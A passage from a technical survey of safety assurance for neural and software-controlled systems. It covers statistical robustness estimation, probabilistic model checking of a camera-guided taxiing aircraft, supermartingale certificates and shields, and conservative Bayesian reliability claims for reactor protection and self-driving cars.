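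An invented example shows how a proof depends on its assumptions. Two aircraft at the same height will meet in 20 seconds and need 80 metres of vertical separation. One flies level. The pilot of the other reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 2.5 metres per second squared until the aircraft is climbing at 7.5 metres per second. It gains 11 metres while accelerating and 90 metres at a steady climb, a total of 101 metres, which is enough. If the pilot reacts after 10 seconds, the aircraft gains only 64 metres. A theorem that assumes a reaction within 5 seconds doesn't cover this slower reaction.

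Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe region with the advisories of an ACAS X version under development and found encounters in which the advisory conflicted with the theorem. This doesn't mean that those encounters would usually end in a collision. The theorem requires an advisory to work for every motion the model allows, while the optimiser weighs each motion by its probability and also penalises unnecessary alerts. The safe region in this form of the theorem also contains only advisories that need no later correction, so an advisory outside it may still work if the system follows it with a stronger one in time. But the comparison did find particular situations for the developers to examine, which an average over simulated encounters could easily have hidden.

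The theorem doesn't cover the horizontal turns that ACAS Xu advises, so it can't simply be combined with the network proofs. Someone would first have to prove which turns are safe in each situation. A verifier could then check that the 45 networks choose only those turns. The remaining risk would come from errors in the assumptions about sensors, aircraft and intruders.

### Estimating failures by sampling

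A second group of researchers gave up proof in exchange for speed. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate how often a small random disturbance, such as a scratch on a camera lens, makes a network give a confident wrong answer. They leave out disturbances that an attacker chooses. Their method needs no access to the inside of the network and works as follows:

1. Take one input that the network classifies correctly and create, say, 1,000 randomly disturbed copies.
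2. For each copy, record the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, transform each score x into (x^λ − 1)/λ, with λ chosen to make the scores as normal as possible, and test again. If they still fail, stop without a result.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation, and read off from the bell curve how often a score would exceed the failure threshold.

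In one example, the scores average about 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and a score above 0.60 counts as a failure. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which on a bell curve gives a failure rate of about 4%. This example used 10,000 copies, enough to estimate the rate by counting the roughly 400 failures directly. The bell curve is useful when failures are too rare to appear in the sample. For example, a threshold 3.7 standard deviations above the mean corresponds to about one failure in 10,000, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

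The method relies heavily on the normal distribution. On a standard set of 10,000 small pictures, fewer than 13% had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, the method gave a result for about 90% of the pictures at one size of disturbance and for 82% of queries over a range of sizes. An average over the cases where it gave a result leaves out the pictures on which the network behaved least regularly.

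Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extended the method from single inputs to whole categories. The tool draws a sample of, for example, aeroplane pictures, discards those that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. With n pictures whose scores span a range r, the chance that the sample average is too high by t or more is at most

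e^(−2nt²/r²).

Levy and colleagues used 100 pictures per category and found robustness between 99.52% and 99.91%. But they allowed an error of 5 percentage points, so these results don't rule out a failure rate of 5%. They set the range r to ten standard deviations of the observed scores, which made the chance of an error that large much smaller but again relies on the normal distribution. Robustness is only certain to lie between 0 and 1, and with r = 1 the formula gives a 61% chance of such an error, which is too high to provide assurance. The network also misclassified 6.3% of the undisturbed test pictures, and the robustness score doesn't count these errors.

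### Checking the estimates against exact counts

Such estimates can be checked for small networks. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes an algorithm that measures exactly how much of an input region is unsafe. A verifier checks whether the region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If it is neither, the algorithm cuts it into smaller pieces, checks each one, and adds up the sizes of the unsafe pieces.

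*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with exact counting on ACAS Xu networks. Their results differed by less than 1%, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours and did not finish within a day on slightly larger problems.

Levy and Perl conclude that the statistical method can be accurate enough for critical systems, but the comparison doesn't support this for rare failures. If the true robustness is 99.0% and the estimate is 99.9%, they differ by less than 1%, but the true failure rate is ten times the estimated one. Levy and Perl also report a language model test in which the estimate was close (94.44% against a true 94.61%) even though the scores were not normally distributed. The failure rate in that test was above 5%, so the sample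 contained many failures and the shape of the far tail had little effect on the estimate.

For a failure rate of one in a billion, the threshold must lie 6 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually a little more than 3 standard deviations above it, so the sample usually contains no scores near the threshold. Suppose one disturbance in 100,000 triggers a confident wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the ordinary variation in scores. A sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a case. In the other 99% of samples, the scores may look normal, and the method could report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is one in 100,000. The normality test can only detect deviations that appear in the sample, although Levy and Katz say that it guarantees sound results.

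Exact counting doesn't have this problem, and it can be useful even if it doesn't finish. The failure rate is at most the share of the region that the algorithm hasn't yet proved safe. If it has proved 99.9% of the region safe, the bound is one in 1,000, without assuming a bell curve. Testers could then draw 3,000 random inputs from the remaining 0.1%. If none causes a failure, the merging rule from the drone study lowers the bound to one in a million with 95% confidence. Both bounds assume that every input in the region is equally likely, which is rarely true of real encounters.

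### A proposal for certification

Levy and Perl want to use RoMA and gRoMA to license AI systems. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without limiting how often those systems may fail. Under their scheme, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances over which it must hold. The developer then runs the statistical test, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's limit. After a major update, the developer repeats the test against the same limit.

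Their example is a camera system for emergency braking. They borrow aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, each weighted by how often it occurs. They give no measured results, and the arithmetic suggests that the test could not produce the required bound. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For an error of at most one in a billion at 99% confidence, with scores between 0 and 1, that size is

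n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures.

Counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion tests without a failure, which is far fewer but still a great many. RoMA also estimates failures per picture, while the limit is per hour. At ten pictures a second, the limit per picture would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several weaknesses, including that random samples can miss a narrow but catastrophic group of inputs. When the scores aren't normally distributed, they suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores are, or counting exhaustively. Narrowing the range could produce a certificate that covers the conditions that suit the test but not those that cause accidents, although Levy and Perl do want the uncertified conditions listed. They also reject formal verification as unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons, but the competition results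 contradict this, at least for small changes to a given input.

The first stage does not depend on any of this. An authority could publicly set the limit and the range of conditions, then accept any evidence that a system stays within the limit under those conditions, whether from proofs, tests without failures or both. It would probably have to choose a limit far above one in a billion, or accept that no developer can yet show compliance by sampling alone.

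## A camera-guided taxiing aircraft and the risk computed from its measured errors

Engineers could state requirements about the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but they cannot write a requirement that specifies what it means to see a taxiway's centre line correctly in a camera image of 72,000 pixels. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked without such a requirement. They measured how often a camera-based network makes each kind of mistake, put those rates into a model of the aircraft and its controller, and computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

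The network, TaxiNet, is part of an experimental Boeing system. It uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

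Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into five zones (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the heading into three classes. Boeing supplied 11,108 images for which the true position was known. Counting the network's estimates for each true state gives a table that machine learning developers call a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
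|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These rates go into a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. At each move, the model randomly draws one estimate of the aircraft's position and one of its heading, using the measured rates for its true state. The controller reacts to these estimates, and fixed rules determine where the aircraft goes. For example, if it steers right from the centre, it ends up in the right-hand zone, pointing right.

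A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the risk. It can do this by working backwards from the last move. With no moves left, the risk is 1 if the aircraft has already failed and 0 otherwise. With one move left, the risk in each state is the average of the risks in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Repeating this step gives the risk for any number of moves. The result is exact for the model, with no sampling error from simulated runs. One query over 29 moves took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

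### Three mistakes in a row

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead. With the published rates, the likeliest way off the taxiway takes three moves. First, the aircraft steers right for no good reason, usually because the network thinks it is pointing left. This has a probability of 26.6%. The aircraft is now right of the centre line and pointing right, but with probability 19.9% it goes straight on instead of turning back. That takes it to the far right, where it goes straight on again with probability 17.2% and leaves the taxiway. The probability of the whole sequence is

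0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.009.

Leaving on the left is much less likely, so the total over three moves is also about 0.9%. The probability of turning too far is about 1.7%.

These figures are large for an aircraft, and they come from a crude model. In the model, a single wrong command moves the aircraft into the next zone. The model also does not specify how long a move takes, so we cannot convert the result into a risk per hour or per flight.

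Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, which checks the network's internal activity for patterns that had accompanied wrong estimates in a separate set of 5,554 images. One such pattern occurred in 755 of those images, and the network was wrong every time. If the guard rejects an image, the camera takes another, and after ten rejections in a row the system aborts. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images.

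| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct zone | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |

A modest gain in accuracy halves the risk, because several mistakes have to coincide before the aircraft fails. The guard would rarely cause an abort if image rejections were independent. With a 17.9% chance of rejecting each image, ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But a dirty lens would spoil the next image as well, so real aborts could be far more common. The model also assumes that the aircraft stays still while the camera tries again, whereas a taxiing aircraft would keep moving.

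### Uncertainty in the measured rates

The error rates are estimated from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to account for the uncertainty. FACT writes the risk as a formula in the unknown error rates, then finds its lowest and highest values as the rates vary within their confidence intervals. The resulting intervals for the risk were narrower with the guard than without it. The calculation is slow, and the researchers could not get beyond three moves within two hours. For the tiny probability of an abort, the intervals did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose, probably because of numerical problems in the optimiser.

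They also left out mistakes that never occurred in the data. Including them made little difference in a smaller calculation over two moves, but they could matter more over longer runs. The network never placed the aircraft on the right in the 398 images taken from the far left, but by the 3/n rule, the true rate of that mistake could still be 0.75%. The mistake would be dangerous because the aircraft may then steer left, off the taxiway.

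Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, show what can happen when an analyst ignores this uncertainty. They simulated a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. The car came too close to the obstacle in 330 of 500 runs. They then tried to predict the failure rate from 181,000 separate observations of the detector at various distances. Models that treated the measured detection rates as exact never gave a range that contained the true probability of safety.

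Their own method did so in every case they tried. It sorts the observations into bins by distance and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for each bin, at a confidence level high enough for all the intervals to be correct together. It then widens each interval, because the detection rate also changes within a bin. The model checker uses the worst rates the intervals allow. The guarantee still depends on how quickly the detection rate is assumed to change with distance, which Cleaveland and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve. The bounds are also loose when the bins are wide.

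### Mistakes that persist

Multiplying 0.266 by 0.199 and 0.172 is correct only if, in a given state, a mistake at one move does not change the probability of a mistake at the next. This is doubtful for a camera. The simulated taxiing aircraft in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) updates its steering every 0.05 seconds, so successive images are almost identical, and a shadow that causes one error will probably cause another.

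Suppose these three mistakes happen only in bad light, which affects 30% of runs and lasts for the whole run. To match the measured rates, their probabilities in bad light must be 89%, 66% and 57%. The probability of the sequence is then 0.3 × 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.57, or about 10%, which is eleven times the figure from the Markov chain. If nothing is known about how the mistakes are related, the measured rates allow any probability from zero to 17.2%, and collecting more single images would not narrow that range.

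*The missing link* (2021) makes a similar point about self-driving cars. A car that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle in several frames may also misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn across its path. Rain or snow can cause the whole series of errors, so the paper proposes a separate formula for each condition that links the error rate per frame to the probability of a dangerous series.

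In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues returned to TaxiNet and split its images into bright and dark. The network got the heading right in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. For each lighting condition, they built a Markov chain and computed the highest probability of failure over 40 moves, given at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts centred and straight.

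| Light during the 40 moves | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled: light drawn afresh at every move | 30.7% |

The network's overall accuracy of 70% implies that about 57% of the images were dark. If that share of runs were dark throughout and the rest bright throughout, the average failure rate would be about 33%, close to the pooled figure. But pooling overstates the risk of a bright run tenfold and badly understates the risk of a dark one, so an airport that allowed the system only in daylight would need the separate figures.

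Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for light that changes in an unknown order. If each stretch of taxiing, in either light, fails with probability at most ε from any acceptable mix of starting states, and the runs that don't fail end in an acceptable mix, then the probability of a failure over k stretches in any order is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε is 2%, the bound for ten stretches is about 18%. They still assume that within each stretch, the network's mistakes depend only on the current state and the light. A skid mark that confuses the network for several seconds breaks that assumption even on a bright day.

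### A new environment

Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed that the images the system sees in use would come from the same distribution as the test images. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check this assumption. They first build a model with intervals for the error rates, as Cleaveland and colleagues did, and compute a bound on the risk. Then they collect data in a new environment and use Bayesian inference to calculate the probability that the error rates there lie inside the original intervals.

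Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target whose position it could see only imperfectly. The calculated probability was between 65% and 78% in four data sets from the original environment and zero in ten environments with a biased sensor, so the check separated the two groups perfectly. But the test was easy, because even in the mildest of the ten, the vehicle's success rate had fallen from 100% to about 50%, and they left out smaller shifts because they could not label them clearly. They also report the median over all states, so the result can look good even if the error rates have changed in nearly half of them.

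The bound was conservative. In the original environment, it guaranteed success in only 58% of runs, while the vehicle succeeded in all of them.

### Certificates for systems too large to enumerate

Model checkers of this kind have to go through a system's states. The taxiing model has only 15 combinations of zone and heading. Peper and colleagues also modelled a toy car using two quantities, position and speed, and that model needed about 23,000 transitions. Dividing five quantities into 100 bins each would give ten billion states.

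A certificate can avoid the list. For this kind of risk, it is a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least L in every dangerous state.
- From any safe state, the average value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.

Mathematicians call a quantity that meets the last condition a supermartingale. If such a function exists, then

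P(the system ever reaches danger) ≤ V(start) / L.

This is Ville's inequality. To prove it, suppose the system stops as soon as it reaches danger. The average value of V never rises, so at any later time it is at most V(start). If p is the probability that the system has reached danger by then, the runs that reached danger alone contribute at least p × L to the average. So p × L cannot exceed V(start), however long the system runs.

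Finding V may be hard, but an engineer can check it by looking at one step of the system at a time, without following a whole run.

### A correct proof with the wrong probability

Consider a walk that starts 15 steps from danger. Each move takes it one step closer with probability 0.4 and one step further away with probability 0.6. Let V be (2/3)ᵏ when the walk is k steps from danger, so V is 1 in danger. The average value after one move is

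0.4 × (2/3)ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.6 × (2/3)ᵏ⁺¹ = (2/3)ᵏ × (0.6 + 0.4) = (2/3)ᵏ.

The average stays the same, so V is a valid certificate. The probability of ever reaching danger is at most (2/3)¹⁵, or about 0.0023.

Now suppose the true probability of a step towards danger is 0.45. The risk is then (0.45/0.55)¹⁵, or about 0.049, over twenty times higher. A proof checker would still accept the proof, because it contains no error. At 0.5, the walk is certain to reach danger eventually.

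If 400 out of 1,000 observed moves went towards danger, the 95% upper bound on the probability of such a move is about 0.426. A certificate built for 0.426 also works for every lower value, and it gives a risk bound of a little over 1%. With 4,000 out of 10,000 moves, the risk bound falls to about 0.4%. Even 10,000 observations that match the assumed rate exactly do not quite support the figure of 0.0023 (0.23%), because small errors in the probability compound over 15 steps.

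Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, build this kind of uncertainty into the certificate. They treat an unknown probability as an extra, unchanging part of the state. One certificate can then cover a range of values for that probability, along with a rule that chooses actions based on the value. Their software finds these certificates automatically for systems described by polynomials, and they tested it on random walks with continuous positions. Someone still has to supply the range, and the certificate gives no guarantee if the true value lies outside it.

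### Neural networks as certificates

For the walk, V is a simple formula. For a robot with a neural controller, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as V. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić call their version a learner-verifier framework, and *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) draws on it. It works in a loop:

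1. The learner trains V on a sample of states and penalises it wherever it breaks one of the conditions.
2. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
3. If the verifier finds states where a condition may fail, the learner adds them to the sample and trains again.

Only the second step has to be reliable, because a badly trained V fails the check.

The verifier cannot test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid and relies on a limit to how fast the functions can change between grid points. Suppose the expected change in V varies by at most 10 per metre and the grid points are 1 centimetre apart. No state is more than half a centimetre from a grid point, so if V falls by at least 0.05 on average at every grid point, it cannot rise on average anywhere in between. A range of 10 metres takes 1,000 points, but a grid that fine over four such quantities takes a trillion,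 so neural certificates bring back part of the problem that certificates were meant to solve. A coarser grid is enough where V falls by more on average, so the verifier can refine the grid only where necessary.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) extends the method to requirements over unlimited time, such as returning to a charging station again and again. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) extends it by connecting certificates to value functions, the estimates of future reward or cost that many learning algorithms already compute.

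*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about checking a certificate while the system runs. In the walk, this could reveal that the assumed probability is wrong. If the true probability is 0.45 instead of 0.4, V rises by about 4% per move on average instead of staying level. A monitor would probably need several hundred moves to distinguish this drift from chance, but it would not have to wait for an accident.

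### Shields

The calculations so far have only measured a given controller's risk, but a shield uses the same kind of calculation to change what the controller does. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A Simplex system has a complex, unverified controller that performs well and a simple, verified one. A switch transfers control to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. The safety filter in the ScenicProver braking study works in much the same way.

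Early shields were meant to make danger impossible. When that can't be done, a probabilistic shield calculates the chance that each action the controller might take will lead to danger, assuming the system acts as safely as possible afterward. It blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold.

However, a threshold for each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose the walk now has two actions. The careful action steps towards danger with probability 0.4, and the fast action does so with probability 0.5. The controller always proposes the fast action, and the shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds 1%. Taking the fast action once, k steps from danger, carries a risk of about 1.08 × (2/3)ᵏ. The shield therefore allows it at 12 or more steps and requires the careful action at 11 or fewer.

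Every allowed fast action has a risk below 1%, yet the walk is certain to reach danger eventually. At 12 or more steps, it has no average drift in either direction, so it always returns to 11. After each return, it has a 0.39% chance of reaching danger before it gets back to 12. After about 180 returns, the total chance of having reached danger is 50%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) develops shields that limit the risk of the whole run, and examines how many actions they must block to do so. One solution is to give each run a risk budget and track what remains. The budgets assigned to the possible next states must average no more than the current budget, and each must cover the lowest risk achievable from that state. The budget is then a supermartingale, so the total risk cannot exceed the starting budget. *ProSh* (2025) includes such a budget in the state. Its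 guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and its theory covers only environments that respond predictably to each action.

### What a shield needs to know

To calculate these risks, a shield needs the probability of each outcome of each action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* therefore describes shielded decisions as safe "within the assumed model". If the careful action really steps towards danger with probability 0.45, the shield's figures are as wrong as the certificate's.

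Several groups have tried to learn the model from experience instead. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a set of models that are consistent with the data and keeps the risk within its limit on the real system with a stated confidence, both during training and afterwards. It blocks fewer actions as the data improve. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the shield while the controller learns. They face an awkward choice, because the controller learns most about risky actions by trying them. (If the possible models disagree, a guardrail can also follow the most cautious plausible one.)

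In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) do without a complete model by training a network to estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre will end safely. In simulated city navigation, this made training considerably safer than a shield that checked only one step ahead, and the controller performed its task equally well. This is good evidence that the method helps, but a learned estimate does not provide a proven bound.

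A shield also needs accurate information about the system's state. *Science of Safe AI* notes that run-time monitors are limited because they lack access to the true state, and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses shields for systems with imperfect perception. With TaxiNet, the published error rates imply that when the aircraft is at the far right and pointing right, the network places it at the centre and pointing straight in about 9% of images. A shield using the same estimate would let the aircraft go straight on and leave the taxiway. The shield would need another source of information, such as satellite positioning, whose errors do not tend to coincide with the camera's.

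## Reactors and self-driving cars judged by design evidence and failure-free operation

In the cases so far, a proof covered some situations or one part of a system, and tests or measured error rates covered the rest. Proofs and other design evidence can also support the belief that a whole program is free of faults. An assessor states this belief as a probability and raises it as the program runs without failure. British researchers developed this approach for the computers that shut down nuclear reactors, and some of them later applied it to self-driving cars.

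### A reactor with two ways to shut down

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Engineers use "demand" to mean an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down, and they measure a protection system by its probability of failure on a random demand.

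The primary system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that in the early 1990s the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the new figure, and later tests supported it with high confidence. But nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulators needed to be.

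As with the voting programs, multiplying the two failure probabilities would underestimate how often both systems fail together, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose both systems handle the same 90% of demands perfectly and each fails on one in 100 of the rest. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Even if their failures on the hard demands are independent, both fail together once in 100,000 demands, ten times as often as multiplication suggests.

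### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply after all. They consider a complex channel A, which surely contains faults, and a channel B so simple that it is "possibly perfect". Perfect here means fault-free: B would never commit a critical failure, however long it ran. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Then

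P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails and an imperfect B, at worst, fails every time A does. The equality holds because whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about the program, even though whether it fails depends on the demand. If we already know p_A, learning that B has a fault therefore doesn't change the probability that A will fail this time.

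Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact. To give it a probability, Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of B as a random draw from all the programs that the same problem and development process could have produced. Then p_B is the share of those programs that contain a fault.

A formal proof is evidence that p_B is small, but it doesn't make p_B zero, because the specification may be wrong. For the same reason, "has a valid proof" cannot replace "is perfect" in the argument.

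### Doubts about both channels at once

In practice, nobody knows p_A or p_B. An assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. For example, if A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less too.

The link matters because the assessor needs the average of p_A × p_B, not the product of their separate averages. Suppose the assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood the requirements well or badly. If they understood them well, p_A is one in 10,000 and p_B is one in 1,000. If they understood them badly, both probabilities are 19 times as high. The averages are then one in 1,000 and one in 100, which multiply to one in 100,000, but the average of the product is 1.8 in 100,000.

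Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to set aside a probability C for faults that affect both channels, and to assume that the system always fails if such a fault exists. If this accounts for all of the dependence, the failure probability is at most about

C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values. With C at one in 100,000, P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the total is 2 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than one in 100,000 for common causes. If P_A and P_B both improve to one in 10,000, their product falls to one in 100 million, but the total stays near one in 100,000 because of C.

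An incident in 2005 shows what C has to cover. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and the one in charge could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Both problems came from a mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer. A proof that each component met its specification would not have revealed that mistake.

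Littlewood and Rushby also describe an alternative by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, summed up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is too, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This needs no assumption of independence, but it gives little information about the average risk. The assessor's beliefs allow a 5% chance that both channels are useless, and that chance alone would make the expected failure probability about one in 20.

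### The worst belief the evidence allows

Bishop and colleagues had found a similar problem in reasoning about single systems. An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands cannot safely treat even the weaker bound of one in 1,000 as certain. The expert has not said how often the system might fail if the claim is wrong. If it would always fail, the expected failure probability is slightly above one in 100, ten times the weaker bound. To justify one in 1,000, the expert would need a little over 99.9% confidence in the original claim.

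This way of reasoning became conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can defend that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation finds the worst result across all priors consistent with those beliefs.

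An assessor is 90% sure that a program is fault-free and has no opinion about how often it would fail if it had faults. If the program then handles 1,000 independent demands without failure, what is the highest probability that it fails on the next one?

The remaining 10% of the belief could lie anywhere. Suppose that it all lies on a single failure probability q. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

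0.1 × q(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰].

The numerator is the probability that the program is faulty, passes 1,000 demands and fails on the next. The denominator is the probability that it passes 1,000 demands. Spreading the 10% over several values of q gives a weighted average of these ratios, so the result cannot be worse than that for the worst single value.

A fault with a failure rate q of one in ten would almost certainly have shown up already, while a rate of one in a million would do little harm. The worst value of q is about 0.00104, which is high enough to matter but still gives the program a 35% chance of passing all 1,000 demands. At that value, the bound on the failure probability is about 3.9 in 100,000, down from one in ten before the tests.

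| Prior belief that the program is fault-free | Upper bound on failure at the next demand, after 1,000 without failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | No useful bound |
| 10% | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 2.8 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 3.7 in a million |

With no belief in fault-freeness, the worst prior puts everything on a program that fails almost every time and passed 1,000 demands by an incredible stroke of luck. The calculation cannot dismiss this explanation, because the assessor has offered no other. (The 3/n bound remains valid, since it uses no prior belief.)

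The belief also limits the risk over a long life. In the same example, the probability of any failure in the next 1,000 demands is at most 2.6%. It never exceeds 10%, however many demands follow, because a fault-free program never fails.

### What one failure does

A single failure proves that the program is not fault-free. The assessor in the example then has no opinion about how unreliable it is, so no bound remains. To get a useful bound after a failure, the assessor must also have some belief that the program is very reliable even if it isn't perfect. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this kind of problem for any number of failures and for beliefs that divide the possible failure rates into several ranges.

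Under a standard prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. A conservative assessor who adopts only a few of the probabilities in that prior needs 46,861. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The standard prior therefore requires about 42,000 fewer tests because of its smooth shape, which nobody had justified.

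Developers would normally repair the fault after a failure. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more conservative to keep counting the failure and assume the repair changed nothing than to ignore all the earlier tests and start again. They also warn that the worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another. An assessor therefore has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

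### How far a self-driving car must drive

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles driven in the US. By the 3/n rule, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse.

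Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, asked how much prior belief would help, without assuming that a car could be perfect. They considered a developer who aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor who is 90% confident before the road tests that the developer has succeeded. In the worst prior consistent with this belief, 90% of the probability lies exactly at the target and the other 10% just above the human rate.

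The odds in favour of the target are then 9 to 1 at the start, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The test miles therefore have to make the bad hypothesis about 2.1 times less likely relative to the good one. This takes

ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles.

If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the odds have to improve 171-fold, and the required distance rises to 476 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would take about eight months to drive the 69 million miles and almost five years to drive the 476 million. No distance can support a claim that the cars are safer than the developer's target, because the assessor never expressed any confidence that they would exceed it.

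Suppose one fatality occurs and the developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, at most 4.12 fatal events per billion miles. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative calculation requires 3.88 billion, even if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the target. The conservative calculation requires more because the assessor doesn't specify how much safer than the target the car might be. Zhao and colleagues allow fatality rates as low as one in a million billion miles. If the 90% confidence is placed on a rate that low, a fatality is almost impossible, so the one that occurred is strong evidence against that rate. An assessor who could also rule out such unrealistically low rates would need fewer miles.

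The calculation assumes that the probability of a fatality is the same for every mile. But developers keep changing their software, so Zhao and colleagues also examined 51 months of Waymo's road tests, in which human drivers took control 528 times. They fitted several models of how software improves as developers fix faults, and the best forecasts gave a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. Such forecasts help to plan tests but can't support a safety claim, because the latest update may have broken the trend, and the models would not reveal this until the next failure.

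### When success lowers confidence

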